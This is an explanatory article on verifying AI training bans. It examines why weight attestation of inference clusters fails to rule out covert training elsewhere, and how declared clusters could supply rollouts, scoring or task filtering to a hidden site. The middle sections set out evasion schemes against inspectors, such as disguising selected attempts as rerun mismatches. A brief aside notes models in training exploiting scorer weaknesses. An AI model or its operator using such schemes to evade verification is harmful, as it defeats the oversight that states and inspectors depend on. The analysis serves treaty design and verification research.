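# How inference clusters with unchanged weights can still serve AI training elsewhere

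## What does it prove that a cluster's model weights have not changed?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. For AI, this mostly means checking the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies and states train and run models. Running a trained model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. Several proposals for an international agreement would halt the training of more capable models but let inference on existing ones continue. Training and inference use the same chips, so verifiers need to be able to tell whether a cluster set aside for inference is also being used for training.

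One possible way to check whether a cluster is involved in training is to monitor its model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training changes these numbers, while ordinary use leaves them the same. But even if the weights are the same in June as they were in January, the cluster may have contributed to training during those months, because it can still produce material that is used to update a model somewhere else.

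### One training step and one request

Training repeats a short cycle many times. A toy model might have a single weight, w = 2, and multiply its input by w. One training example could pair the input 3 with the correct answer 9.

The forward pass runs the input through the model, giving 2 × 3 = 6. The error, measured as the squared difference, is (6 − 9)² = 9. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. Here it is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, and the minus sign means that raising w would lower the error. The weight w is still 2 at this point, because only the optimiser step changes it. With a learning rate (which scales the step) of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18, and the model now outputs 6.54, which is slightly closer to 9.

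A real model follows the same cycle at a much larger scale. The forward pass computes L(θ), the average error over a batch of examples, where θ is all the weights together. The backward pass computes the gradient g = ∇L(θ). The simplest optimiser step then replaces θ with θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Common optimisers smooth g with running averages of past gradients, kept in memory as "optimiser state", but the weights still change only in the optimiser step. *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022), which concerns chips that calculate inside their own memory, likewise describes both passes as multiplications on "stationary weights" that only the update changes.

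Training software often runs several backward passes for each update. The test runs for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by default accumulated gradients over four small batches before each optimiser step, so the weights did not change during the four backward passes. The update can also happen on a different machine. Anyone who has a copy of the toy model with w = 2 and receives the gradient, −18, can update their copy to 2.18 on their own computer while the original stays at 2.

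An inference request uses only forward passes. The model reads the prompt, keeps intermediate results in a cache, and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software picks a token, appends it and runs another forward pass, until the answer is complete. The cache grows and empties, but the chips only read the weights. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025), a proposal for matching types of computer memory to types of data, describes weights during inference as "typically immutable". In training, the hardware also writes weights, along with gradients and optimiser state.

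### Why an agreement might ban one and permit the other

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the kind of agreement at issue, in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and keep running existing models on the grounds that those are not catastrophically dangerous. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), sets the prohibition at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett targets training largely for a practical reason. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model runs on a handful, so a ban on use would have to cover far smaller installations.

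Switching off every chip would also work, and inspectors could easily confirm it. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that AI systems may by then be creating a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services, which is a reason to keep inference running. Inspectors would then need to check that the chips are not training AI, because most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report (2026) notes.

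Barnett adds that the sharp division between training and inference reflects how AI is currently built and might blur. Reinforcement learning has arguably blurred it already, because the model learns from how well its attempts at tasks score, and making those attempts is inference.

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the hardware and makes a claim about it, and the verifier checks the claim. In an agreement between states, the prover may be a government that answers for every company on its territory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that the prover is willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear compliant. This seems the right assumption for a treaty between rivals.

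A declared cluster is hardware that the prover has reported as inference-only and opened to monitoring. Undeclared compute is AI hardware that the verifier does not know of or does not monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of confirming that declared uses are what the prover claims from the task of confirming that no large undeclared uses exist. As a rule of thumb, it treats a verification regime as only as strong as its weakest task, but it acknowledges in a footnote that this overlooks small violations in declared and undeclared compute that add up. A declared cluster that assists a hidden one is a similar case, except that the declared cluster may be doing exactly the work its operator reported.

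### Where the idea of watching weights came from

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, and in training every slice changes after each gradient step. Shavit proposed checking for these changes with firmware that would interrupt each chip at random moments, copy its slice to storage, and compute a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string that changes if even one weight changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The verifier can keep the hash as a record of the weights without seeing them. The moments have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in weights that would pass inspection just beforehand. In Shavit's example figures, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, and inspectors examine only a sample of the chips.

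The snapshots were meant as evidence of which training had taken place. For each snapshot, the prover would have to produce a record of data and settings that leads to exactly those weights. Inference comes up only in a footnote, as an easy case that inspectors could handle similarly. An honest inference cluster would keep producing the same hashes.

An appendix to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), a study of what cloud companies could observe about their customers, lists possible signs that a workload is training, including power draw, network traffic and "modification of weights in memory". Heim and colleagues reasoned that weights and activations (the intermediate results of a forward pass) are typically the only large structures in memory, so it should be possible to observe whether a program writes to the region that holds the weights. They judged that this method could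 not yet be implemented, but that it would be difficult to evade because efficient training has to modify weights in memory.

Scher and Thiergart included the entry in their own catalogue of mechanisms, crediting Heim and colleagues. They rated its feasibility as medium, with a development time of under three years, and said it was unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be.

The adversary has changed from a cloud customer to a state. A customer who wants to train on rented chips has to update weights on those chips, and disguising the updates slows the training. A state with a second, hidden site can update the weights there, so "difficult to evade" is a fair judgement for the customer but not a reliable one for the state.

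### What follows from a sound attestation

Weight attestation is evidence, usually a hash, that the weights on some hardware are the declared ones and have not changed. Nobody can yet provide such evidence in a form that rival states would accept. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones treaty verification most needs are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area of the chip that hashes the weights and the inference code. They thought the technique was very close to production but were unsure whether existing chips could protect it well enough.

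Suppose the hashes are genuine, they cover every chip, and the checks are so frequent that nobody could alter the weights and restore them in between. Strictly, this proves only that no optimiser step on this hardware changed the attested weights during the period checked. In the toy example, w stayed at 2 throughout.

How much an attestation of unchanged weights proves depends on what it covers, and proposals do not always make that clear. In the weaker version, (a), it covers only the declared weight file. The operator could still train on the same cluster, either by loading a second copy of the model and training that, or by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the main ones while those stay fixed. With an adapter a, the toy model multiplies its input by w + a, where a starts at 0. The gradient for a is again −18, and one optimiser step moves a to 0.18.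 The model now outputs 6.54, as it would if w had been updated instead, but the hash of w is unchanged.

The stronger version, (b), adds that nothing else in memory acts as a model, whether a second network, an adapter, or a copy in training. Only (b) lets the verifier conclude that this hardware did not update any model.

Version (b) is also much harder to establish. Heim and colleagues nearly assume it by treating weights and activations as the only large structures in memory. That is a fair description of ordinary workloads, but a cheating prover could run a different kind, and an adapter can be small. Inference also keeps a cache whose contents constantly change for legitimate reasons, so the verifier cannot simply require memory to stay unchanged. Even the declared weights take some work to find because, as Shavit observed, different programs store them in different places. Shavit suggested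 logging the memory regions that the prover names, together with the compiled code, so that inspectors could later trace what the code did with those regions. To rule out a second model, inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the memory.

Suppose (b) also holds, and two clusters run the same model on the same million prompts with the same random choices. One sends its answers to customers. The other sends them to a hidden site, where a smaller set of chips trains a different model on them. The contents of their memory match bit for bit at every moment, so inspecting the weights or anything else in memory can't tell the clusters apart. They differ only in where the answers go. (Gradients are a less clear-cut case, because a backward pass does leave traces in the computation and in memory, though none in the weights.) However good the attestation is, showing that no update happened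 on a cluster doesn't prove that the cluster had no part in training.

Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning. Developers could use the 95% of their compute that is under verification to generate rollouts, which are recorded attempts at tasks, and use the remaining 5%, in covert data centres, to calculate the updates. The percentages are illustrative. This would ordinarily count as one training run, and most of its computation could pass a perfect weight attestation, provided that rollouts from a frozen model remain useful for training a model that keeps changing.

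Among its examples of things to verify, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) lists "only inference and not training" separately from the claim that a cluster serves one specific model that has passed certain tests. Weight attestation is direct evidence for the claim about the specific model, but only partial evidence for "only inference", even under (b).

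### When new weights may be loaded

An agreement may not require a permanent freeze. Barnett would let some training continue, with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe domains, and operators will want to install corrected or newly approved models. The attestation then has to show that the hash of the weights always matches an entry on a list approved by the verifier, and that it changes only when the loading of a new model is recorded.

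The reasoning above still applies between loadings of new weights. Loading is different because it brings information into the cluster, and a hash identifies a file but doesn't show where the weights were trained. If the new file came from a hidden training run, approving it would mean that the declared cluster's rollouts again came from a recent version of that run's model. Approval therefore has to include checking where the weights came from, and something like Shavit's training records would work for this. The frequency of loading also matters. Replacing the weights once a year would probably do little to help a remote training run, but replacing them every hour might help it nearly as much as a direct connection.

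A cluster whose weights stay fixed between loadings could still send out three kinds of output that are useful for training elsewhere. They differ in the incoming traffic they need, and only gradients ordinarily require the cluster to run more than forward passes.

| Route | What leaves the cluster | What must come in | Backward pass on the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts for reinforcement learning elsewhere | Recorded attempts at tasks, with or without scores | Tasks; also newer weights or an adapter, if the attempts are to keep pace with the model in training | No |
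| Synthetic data (training data that a model writes or rewrites) | Text or other model output | Prompts, or source material to rewrite | No |
| Gradients for a remote model | Gradients, perhaps compressed | Training examples; also the remote model's latest changes, if the gradients are to stay accurate | Yes, in the ordinary method |

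## How can a cluster with fixed weights take part in reinforcement learning run elsewhere?

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which a declared cluster could make for a hidden site without changing its own weights. This is difficult because the model in training keeps changing, and the attempts should come from that model or one close to it.

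### One coding task from prompt to update

A reinforcement-learning system has a generator, an environment, a scorer and a trainer. The generator is a copy of the model running on ordinary inference software. If the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, the generator reads the task and writes some reasoning followed by code. The environment is whatever the model acts on. For coding, this is usually a sandbox, an isolated container where the code can run without doing damage. On harder tasks, the model uses the sandbox many times to read files, run commands and correct errors.

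The scorer then turns the result into a number, in this case by running unit tests and giving 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths and coding problems this way. They gave no credit for passing only some of the tests, so that the model would gain nothing by memorising the public ones.

The generator attempts each task several times, usually 8 or 16 according to *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Most open projects use a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which calculates an "advantage" for each attempt by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation in this example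 is 0.43, so the two passing attempts get +1.73 and the six failing ones get −0.58. The trainer then runs a backward pass and an optimiser step, which make the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely. It sends the new weights to the generator, and the next round begins.

Only the trainer runs backward passes or changes weights. The generator runs forward passes, and the sandbox and unit tests run on ordinary processors.

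### Correcting for an older generator

Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces the attempt y when given the task x. If the model in training made N attempts itself, the basic policy gradient is

g = (1/N) Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x_i)

where A_i is the advantage of attempt i. The trainer moves the weights a small step in the direction of g, which raises the expected score.

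Now suppose that an older model, with weights φ, made the attempts. The sample then reflects the older model's habits. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each attempt by how much more likely the current model is to produce it:

g = (1/N) Σ ρ_i A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x_i), with ρ_i = π_θ(y_i|x_i) / π_φ(y_i|x_i)

If the older model sorted the list first in 20% of its attempts and the current model does so in 50%, each attempt that sorts first counts 2.5 times and every other attempt 0.625 times, which restores the current model's proportions. The correction works badly when the two models behave very differently. If the older model sorted the list first in only one attempt in 1,000, each of those attempts would count 500 times, and a batch of 512 attempts would have a 60% chance of containing none. The estimate would still be right on average but would vary widely between batches.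 *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this variance as growing without bound as the models diverge.

Most systems compute the ratio for each token and "clip" it, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a successful attempt stops contributing to the update once the current model is 20% more likely than the generator to produce it, and the same happens to a token in a failed attempt once the current model is 20% less likely to produce it. Clipping keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. With an old generator, though, more tokens will already be past these limits before training on them begins, so they won't contribute to the update at all.

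Only text has to leave the declared cluster. The ratio also requires the generator's probabilities, but the trainer can compute them from the text if it has a copy of the generator's weights, and an operator would certainly have a copy of its own frozen model. Jaghouar and colleagues computed their token probabilities on the training cluster because those from their inference software were not stable enough.

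### Generation's share of the computation

In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that generates and trains on separate chips. They gave three-quarters of the chips to generation after finding in early tests that an even split was slower. In INTELLECT-2, people around the world contributed machines over the internet to generate attempts, while a central cluster did the training. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took about 4.5 times as many operations as training, or 82% of the total. Chen and colleagues describe four runs in which models learned to fix bugs in real software.

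| Run | Model | Chips generating | Chips training | Share generating | Time the trainer stood idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 96 to 288 | 32 to 96 | 75% | Not reported |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Varied | Varied | 82% of operations | Very little |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 192 | 64 | 75% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% |
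| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 24 | 32, later 48 | 43%, later 33% | 30% to 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-235B Thinking, other software | 64 | 32 | 67% | 60% |

The lower shares in the table understate the need for generating chips, because in those runs the trainer spent much of its time waiting for attempts. In the run with 192 generating chips, the generator delivered 1.95 usable attempts per second, while the trainer could have handled 2.75. If throughput grows in proportion to chips, keeping the trainer busy would have taken about 270 generating chips, or 81% of the total. The same calculation for GLM-5, whose trainer could process five times what the generator delivered, gives 83%. However, that run was wasteful because on an average of 55% of the problems, every attempt passed, so every advantage in those groups was zero and the attempts contributed nothing to training.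 With harder problems, the run would have needed fewer generating chips.

About 80% therefore seems a reasonable estimate for this kind of training, although it comes from open projects, and the largest laboratories may split their chips differently. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share to rise because, as tasks get harder, fewer attempts succeed and more contain little worth learning from. In the Qwen3 run with 192 generating chips, the system already discarded 60% of the attempts it started, mostly because it launched more than it needed and did not wait for the slow ones.

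### The refresh that attestation would catch

In all these systems, the generator receives new weights throughout the run. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps in 14.8 hours, or one new version every three and a half minutes. Their 32-billion-parameter model had a new version every 31 minutes, and INTELLECT-2's steps took about 22 minutes. Many open systems now follow a design called PipelineRL, which loads new weights while the generator is mid-attempt, so an attempt can begin under one version of the model and end under another.

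Sound weight attestation would easily catch regular weight updates. A cluster that generated attempts for the smallest AReaL run would have shown around 250 different weight hashes in under 15 hours. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* also lists regularly uploading new weights as a hurdle for a developer who generates attempts on monitored machines. So strict attestation hinders reinforcement learning as people now do it. How much it would slow a determined state depends on how well a model can learn from an outdated model's attempts.

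### How old can the attempts be?

Staleness is how far the generator lags behind the model in training. Published figures measure it in either training steps or optimiser updates. A training step usually means one batch of attempts, which the trainer often splits into several updates. In INTELLECT-2, for example, each step contained eight updates, so a lag of two steps was a lag of about 16 updates.

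Small lags do almost no harm to training. Jaghouar and colleagues tested lags of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and saw no difference, then ran INTELLECT-2 with a lag of two steps. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, trained its 106-billion-parameter successor on 512 chips with attempts that were always a few steps old (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*).

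Fu and colleagues tested longer lags by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with different limits on the age of the attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the model scored 29.3% before training and 42.0% after training on fresh attempts. With the standard method, it scored 41.8% when attempts could be one step old, 35.7% at eight steps and 34.0% with no limit. They then changed the clipping to measure each token against a recent version of the model instead of the one that had made the attempt. This raised the scores to 41.0% at eight steps, 38.7% at 16 and 36.9% with no limit, so even the run with no limit kept about 60% of the gain from training on fresh attempts. Each setting had only one run, though, and an odd 23.3% for the standard method at four steps suggests that the results are noisy. AReaL also kept sending new weights to the generator in the runs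 with no limit, so they didn't test a frozen generator.

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) used a much longer lag in *Prosperity Before Collapse*. They stored each batch of attempts and trained on it 256 updates later, or 64 steps at four updates per step, using every attempt once. They trained six models on maths problems and averaged the results over eight maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh attempts | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
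|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

Standard GRPO lost 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues turned clipping off. The models then learned much faster from the old attempts, sometimes as fast as from fresh ones, until training collapsed. They concluded that the old attempts still contained most of the useful information and that clipping had been discarding it. Clipping mostly removed tokens where the model had been unsure what to write next, such as "First" or "Thus" at the start of a reasoning step, and these tend to be the most informative.

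Their own method, M2PO, removes far fewer tokens. It calculates (log ρ)² for each token that clipping might affect, then drops the tokens with the largest values until the average of the rest falls below 0.04. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it removed 0.06% of tokens, compared with the 1.22% that GRPO clipped. M2PO roughly matched or beat GRPO trained on fresh attempts on every model (last column of the table), and it also matched it in a test on coding problems.

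I would not read these results as showing that staleness has stopped mattering, because other methods do poorly in the same conditions.

When Zheng and colleagues trained the Llama model with a lag of 256 updates, four of the five alternatives they tried, including AReaL's, tended to break down early. Reusing a batch of attempts can also hurt training. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy under all three algorithms tested. *BAPO* (2025) reports that a model's outputs lose variety faster with staler data, so the model explores fewer new approaches.

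The learning rate also matters, because staleness does harm only to the extent that the model has changed. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without any correction for staleness. They refreshed the generator every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried several learning rates. Training was stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was below roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed above that, so doubling the interval halved the highest stable learning rate. With a refresh every 32 updates, the 3-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 1,400 updates at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, but collapsed after 320 updates at 10⁻⁷.

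### A generator that never changes

The generator kept improving in all of these experiments, though with a delay. A frozen generator is a harder case because it falls further behind for as long as the run continues.

If the hidden run starts from the same model that the declared cluster serves, the first batch of attempts is fresh. The next few batches are only slightly stale, well within what AReaL and INTELLECT-2 tolerated. After that, the evidence is thin. The closest test is the first 256 updates in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, who trained on new attempts by the original model during this phase because no older version existed. They report that the reward stayed flat during these updates and then caught up quickly. If the reward was measured on the attempts used for training, it would have stayed flat however much the model was learning, because the original model had made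 all of them. But test accuracy also lagged at first, which suggests that learning was slower.

The results of Song and colleagues look less promising for a frozen generator. With no refreshes, the refresh interval is as long as the whole run, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ their stability limit would allow only about 30 updates. When their unstable runs collapsed depended on the learning rate, not the refresh interval, and at this rate the collapse would come after about 320 updates. Some of these runs improved before they collapsed, so a trainer that tested its model regularly could stop in time and keep the gains. This extrapolates far beyond the refresh intervals they measured, which were at most 32 updates, and a method like M2PO might do better.

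The tasks impose another limit, which better algorithms would not remove. A model learns from a group of attempts at a task only if some succeed and some fail. In an ordinary run, the generator improves, so it begins to solve occasional tasks that were once too hard, and the developers can move on to harder ones. A frozen generator solves the same tasks at the same rate after six months as on the first day. A large cluster can partly make up for this by making more attempts, which helps with tasks the model rarely solves but not with those it never solves. If the model solves a task once in 100 tries, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

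Failed attempts also become less useful, because they show the old model's mistakes, many of which the new one may no longer make. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse of training on stale data to tokens in failed attempts that the current model is now unlikely to produce. Lowering their probability further destabilises the model. The same study found that stale attempts still contained a useful signal, which suggests that a hidden trainer might do best to keep the frozen generator's successes and drop many of its failures.

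Another way around the problem is to weight samples by a ratio that does not depend on the current model. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the generator with a fixed target distribution, so the ratio does not drift during training. Training stayed largely stable over 24 updates on the same batch. This result is for diffusion language models, which do not write text strictly from left to right, and a full training run takes far more than 24 updates.

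The operator could also steer a frozen generator through its prompts, for example by adding worked solutions from the hidden model. This would bring the generator's attempts closer to what the hidden model would write, though probably not as close as new weights would.

### Work that needs no refresh

Several other jobs in reinforcement learning suit a fixed model, and some of them require one.

**Scoring.** Unit tests can score code, but no simple program can score an essay or a piece of legal advice. For such tasks, developers use a reward model, which is trained to output a score, or a judge, which is a general language model given grading instructions. Chen and colleagues also mention process reward models, which score an attempt turn by turn. All of these run only forward passes. Keeping the scorer fixed makes scores from different weeks comparable, although a model in training may learn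 to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. A reward model that reads an attempt and returns one number needs little computation, because a chip can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. Jaghouar and colleagues checked finished attempts by rereading them, which could be up to 100 times faster than generating them. A judge that reasons at length before grading might use as much computation as the generator.

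**Comparing with the starting model.** GRPO often includes a penalty that keeps the model in training from drifting too far from a fixed reference, usually the model it started as. Calculating the penalty requires the reference model's probability for every token of each new attempt. If the declared cluster serves that starting model, it already has the weights needed to compute these probabilities. It would have to return them as well as text, which is a less common request.

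**Simulating users and environments.** When a model is being trained to handle customer complaints, a second language model can play the customers. It can also stand in for a colleague, an opponent in a negotiation or software that is awkward to install. The simulator's weights can stay fixed because it does not have to improve along with the model in training. None of the runs in the table of chip counts used a simulator, as their tasks were maths and code, so those figures don't show how much computation one would take. The simulator would need constant two-way traffic with the hidden site, since each side has to wait for the other's reply. At the declared cluster, this would look much like serving a chatbot user.

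A cluster with fixed weights can help choose the training tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved when they trained it on an unfiltered set of maths problems, but improved considerably when they kept only the problems it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then used the same small model, with its weights unchanged, to filter the tasks for their 32-billion-parameter run. Eight attempts at each of the 285,000 tasks in their dataset comes to almost 2.3 million attempts. The main run generated that many in about 550 steps, although a smaller model needs less compute for each attempt. The output is only a list of tasks with a success rate for each.

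The frozen model can generate the first round of attempts by trying a large collection of tasks many times, and the scorer can pick out the successes. A hidden trainer can use these for its first updates or imitate them through ordinary supervised training. It could then continue with fresh attempts generated on its own chips. Staleness is hardly a problem because the declared cluster does its work before the hidden run begins.

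### What each strength of attestation leaves open

If the attestation covers only the declared weight file, as in version (a) from the previous section, the cluster can still fill every role. That includes fresh generation, because the hidden site can send the cluster updates for a second model or an adapter every few minutes.

If the attestation also rules out any other model in memory (version (b)), but the operator may load new weights from time to time, the cluster's usefulness for generation depends on how often this happens and where the weights come from. At INTELLECT-2's pace of 22 minutes per step, a lag of 256 updates is about half a day if each step contains eight updates, and about a day if it contains four. Zheng and colleagues found almost no loss at that lag with M2PO, so loading the hidden run's latest weights once a day might be enough to keep the declared cluster useful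 as a generator, at least for models and tasks like theirs. Longer tasks, such as the software tasks they mention on which a single attempt can take over 100 minutes, would allow even less frequent loading, because slower steps mean fewer updates per day. To prevent this, a limit on how often weights may change would have to be much stricter than one load per day, unless the verifier can reliably recognise weights that come from a hidden run.

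If version (b) holds and the weights never change, the cluster can no longer act as an up-to-date generator. It can still score attempts, calculate the reference model's probabilities, simulate users, filter tasks and supply first-round attempts. It can keep generating attempts after that, but with the methods tested so far, they would probably become less useful as the hidden model moves away from the frozen one.

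## How much could a small undeclared training cluster gain from such help?

A cluster with frozen weights can do some of the work for a hidden site that is training a model. The speedup depends on how much of the work the hidden site can hand over and how useful the returned attempts are.

### Clymer's 95/5 split

Clymer argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* that a state might keep training at close to its former efficiency by generating attempts on the monitored 95% of its compute and updating the model on a hidden 5%. Most attempts contain little worth learning from, so the hidden site could train on only the best few.

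In this scheme, the monitored machines secretly run the model in training instead of the declared one. Clymer assumes that inspectors limit each server rack's traffic to 100 kilobytes per second. To send new weights, the developer would split the model into independent parts of about 3 gigabytes, each small enough for one rack. Sending one part would take a little over eight hours, roughly 100 times the usual gap between updates, but Clymer doubts that the delay would matter much. The model's attempts then have to leave the cluster while inspectors rerun a sample of its outputs on the declared model. Because reruns never match perfectly, about 1% of outputs could differ in current prototypes without raising suspicion, so the developer would pass off its best 1% of attempts as such mismatches.

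Sound attestation of type (b) would stop this scheme, because it rules out any model in memory except the declared one. The declared cluster could still generate attempts with its own frozen model. These would be less useful to the hidden site because they go stale, but easier to send out. They are outputs of the declared model, so a rerun would reproduce them and the 1% limit would not apply.

### A formula for the gain

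Clymer does not calculate the speed-up. The following simple model, which does not come from the literature, gives a rough figure.

Suppose generation takes a share g of the computation in a training run and updates take the remaining 1 − g. A hidden site that does everything itself can spend only 1 − g of its computing power on updates. If a declared cluster takes over the generation, the site can spend all of it on updates, which multiplies its pace by

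1 / (1 − g)

This is 5 at g = 0.8, roughly the share in the open projects described earlier, and 20 at g = 0.95. The formula assumes that the hidden site is the bottleneck, so the declared cluster must be large enough to keep it supplied. The declared cluster therefore needs g/(1 − g) times the hidden site's computing power, which is 4 times at g = 0.8 and 19 times at g = 0.95, the same ratio as in Clymer's split.

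Now suppose that training on a frozen model's attempts yields only a fraction e of the progress that fresh attempts would. The gain falls to

e / (1 − g)

Outsourcing therefore helps only when e is greater than 1 − g. At g = 0.8, the frozen model's attempts need only be more than a fifth as useful as fresh ones.

In a hypothetical example, a state has 5,000 hidden chips and 95,000 declared ones. It plans a training run that needs 60,000 chip-months, with 48,000 for generation and 12,000 for updates. The hidden chips alone would take 12 months to finish the run.

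| Who generates the attempts | Usefulness (e) | Chip-months of updates | Duration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | 1 | 12,000 | 12 months | 1 |
| Declared cluster | 1 | 12,000 | 2.4 months | 5 |
| Declared cluster | 0.5 | 24,000 | 4.8 months | 2.5 |
| Declared cluster | 0.2 | 60,000 | 12 months | 1 |
| Declared cluster | 0.1 | 120,000 | 24 months | 0.5 |

Whatever the value of e, the declared cluster would use 20,000 of its chips to keep the hidden site busy.

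In practice, e would start near 1 and fall as the hidden model moved away from the frozen one. The state would do best to use the declared cluster until e fell to 0.2, then generate attempts on its own hidden chips. If e were 1 for the first third of the run, 0.5 for the second and below 0.2 for the last, the thirds would take 0.8, 1.6 and 4 months. The whole run would take 6.4 months instead of 12, a gain of just under 2.

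The existing experiments on staleness don't give a value for e. They mainly report how accurate the model became rather than how fast it learned, and none of them kept the generator frozen throughout.

The formula also covers only reinforcement learning. Outsourcing rollouts would not help the hidden site pretrain a new model, although a state that starts from a copy of its declared model can skip pretraining.

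### Training on selected attempts

In the example, the declared cluster has 95,000 chips and needs only 20,000 of them to keep the hidden site supplied. If it used all of them, it could make 4.75 attempts for every one that the hidden site has time to train on, and the site could pick the best 21%. Clymer describes the site picking the top 5%, apparently by treating the site's share of the compute as the share of attempts it keeps. But training on an attempt takes less computation than generating it, so the site wouldn't have to be that selective.

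Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. Their method makes n attempts at each task and trains on the m whose scores vary the most. If each attempt either passes or fails, the method keeps equal numbers of successes and failures where there are enough of both. They compared it with standard GRPO on maths and chemistry problems, using models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and keeping one attempt in four. In all six set-ups, their method reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster.

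In the four set-ups that used a single chip, both methods trained on the same number of attempts per step. The speed-up there must therefore have come from choosing better attempts, and it outweighed the time spent generating the extra ones. A hidden site would not have to spend that time. If the result holds for much larger models, selection could raise the gain from 5 to at least 8.5, provided the attempts are fresh.

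That would still fall short of Clymer's suggestion that training might continue almost as efficiently as before. Without an agreement, the state could use all 100,000 chips and finish the example run in 0.6 months. To match this, the hidden site would need a gain of 20, so the model would have to learn as much from each selected attempt as from four average ones. With a gain of 8.5, the site would train at a little over 40% of the former pace.

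Selection also has limits. Xu and colleagues varied the number of attempts generated (n) and kept (m) for one 3-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. With 64 attempts per task, accuracy fell little until they kept only four, or one in sixteen. They recommend keeping between one in two and one in four, and describe one in sixteen as still viable. Clymer cites the same experiment as evidence that performance starts to degrade at one in sixteen. Keeping only the top 1% is much more selective than anything they tested.

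Keeping one in sixteen attempts may have worked poorly because four attempts are too few to learn from, however many are discarded. A state with plenty of declared compute could make several hundred attempts at each task and keep sixteen. However, results in the experiment also got worse above 128 attempts per task. This was partly because generation slowed down on a single chip, which would not affect the hidden site. But the extra attempts also added little variety, and that problem would remain, so the state might do better to spread the extra generation over more tasks.

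Selecting attempts is harder when the model generating them is frozen. When Xu and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring attempts, the trained model did worse, because training also requires failed attempts. But failures from an outdated model are the attempts most likely to destabilise training. Xu and colleagues generated each batch with the current model, so their results don't show how a hidden site should balance these two problems. I wouldn't apply the factor of 1.7 to attempts from a frozen model.

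### How much compute could stay hidden

The gain multiplies whatever computing power the state has hidden. Clymer's figure of 5% is an assumption. According to Clymer, intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%. Clymer expects chips to be easier to count but still doubts that anyone could tell whether China had diverted 5% of its compute.

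A median error does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. A researcher writing for Good Authority found that since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have underestimated other countries' progress on weapons programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated it. If the same pattern holds for chips, a verifier's count is more likely to miss hidden chips than to include ones that don't exist.

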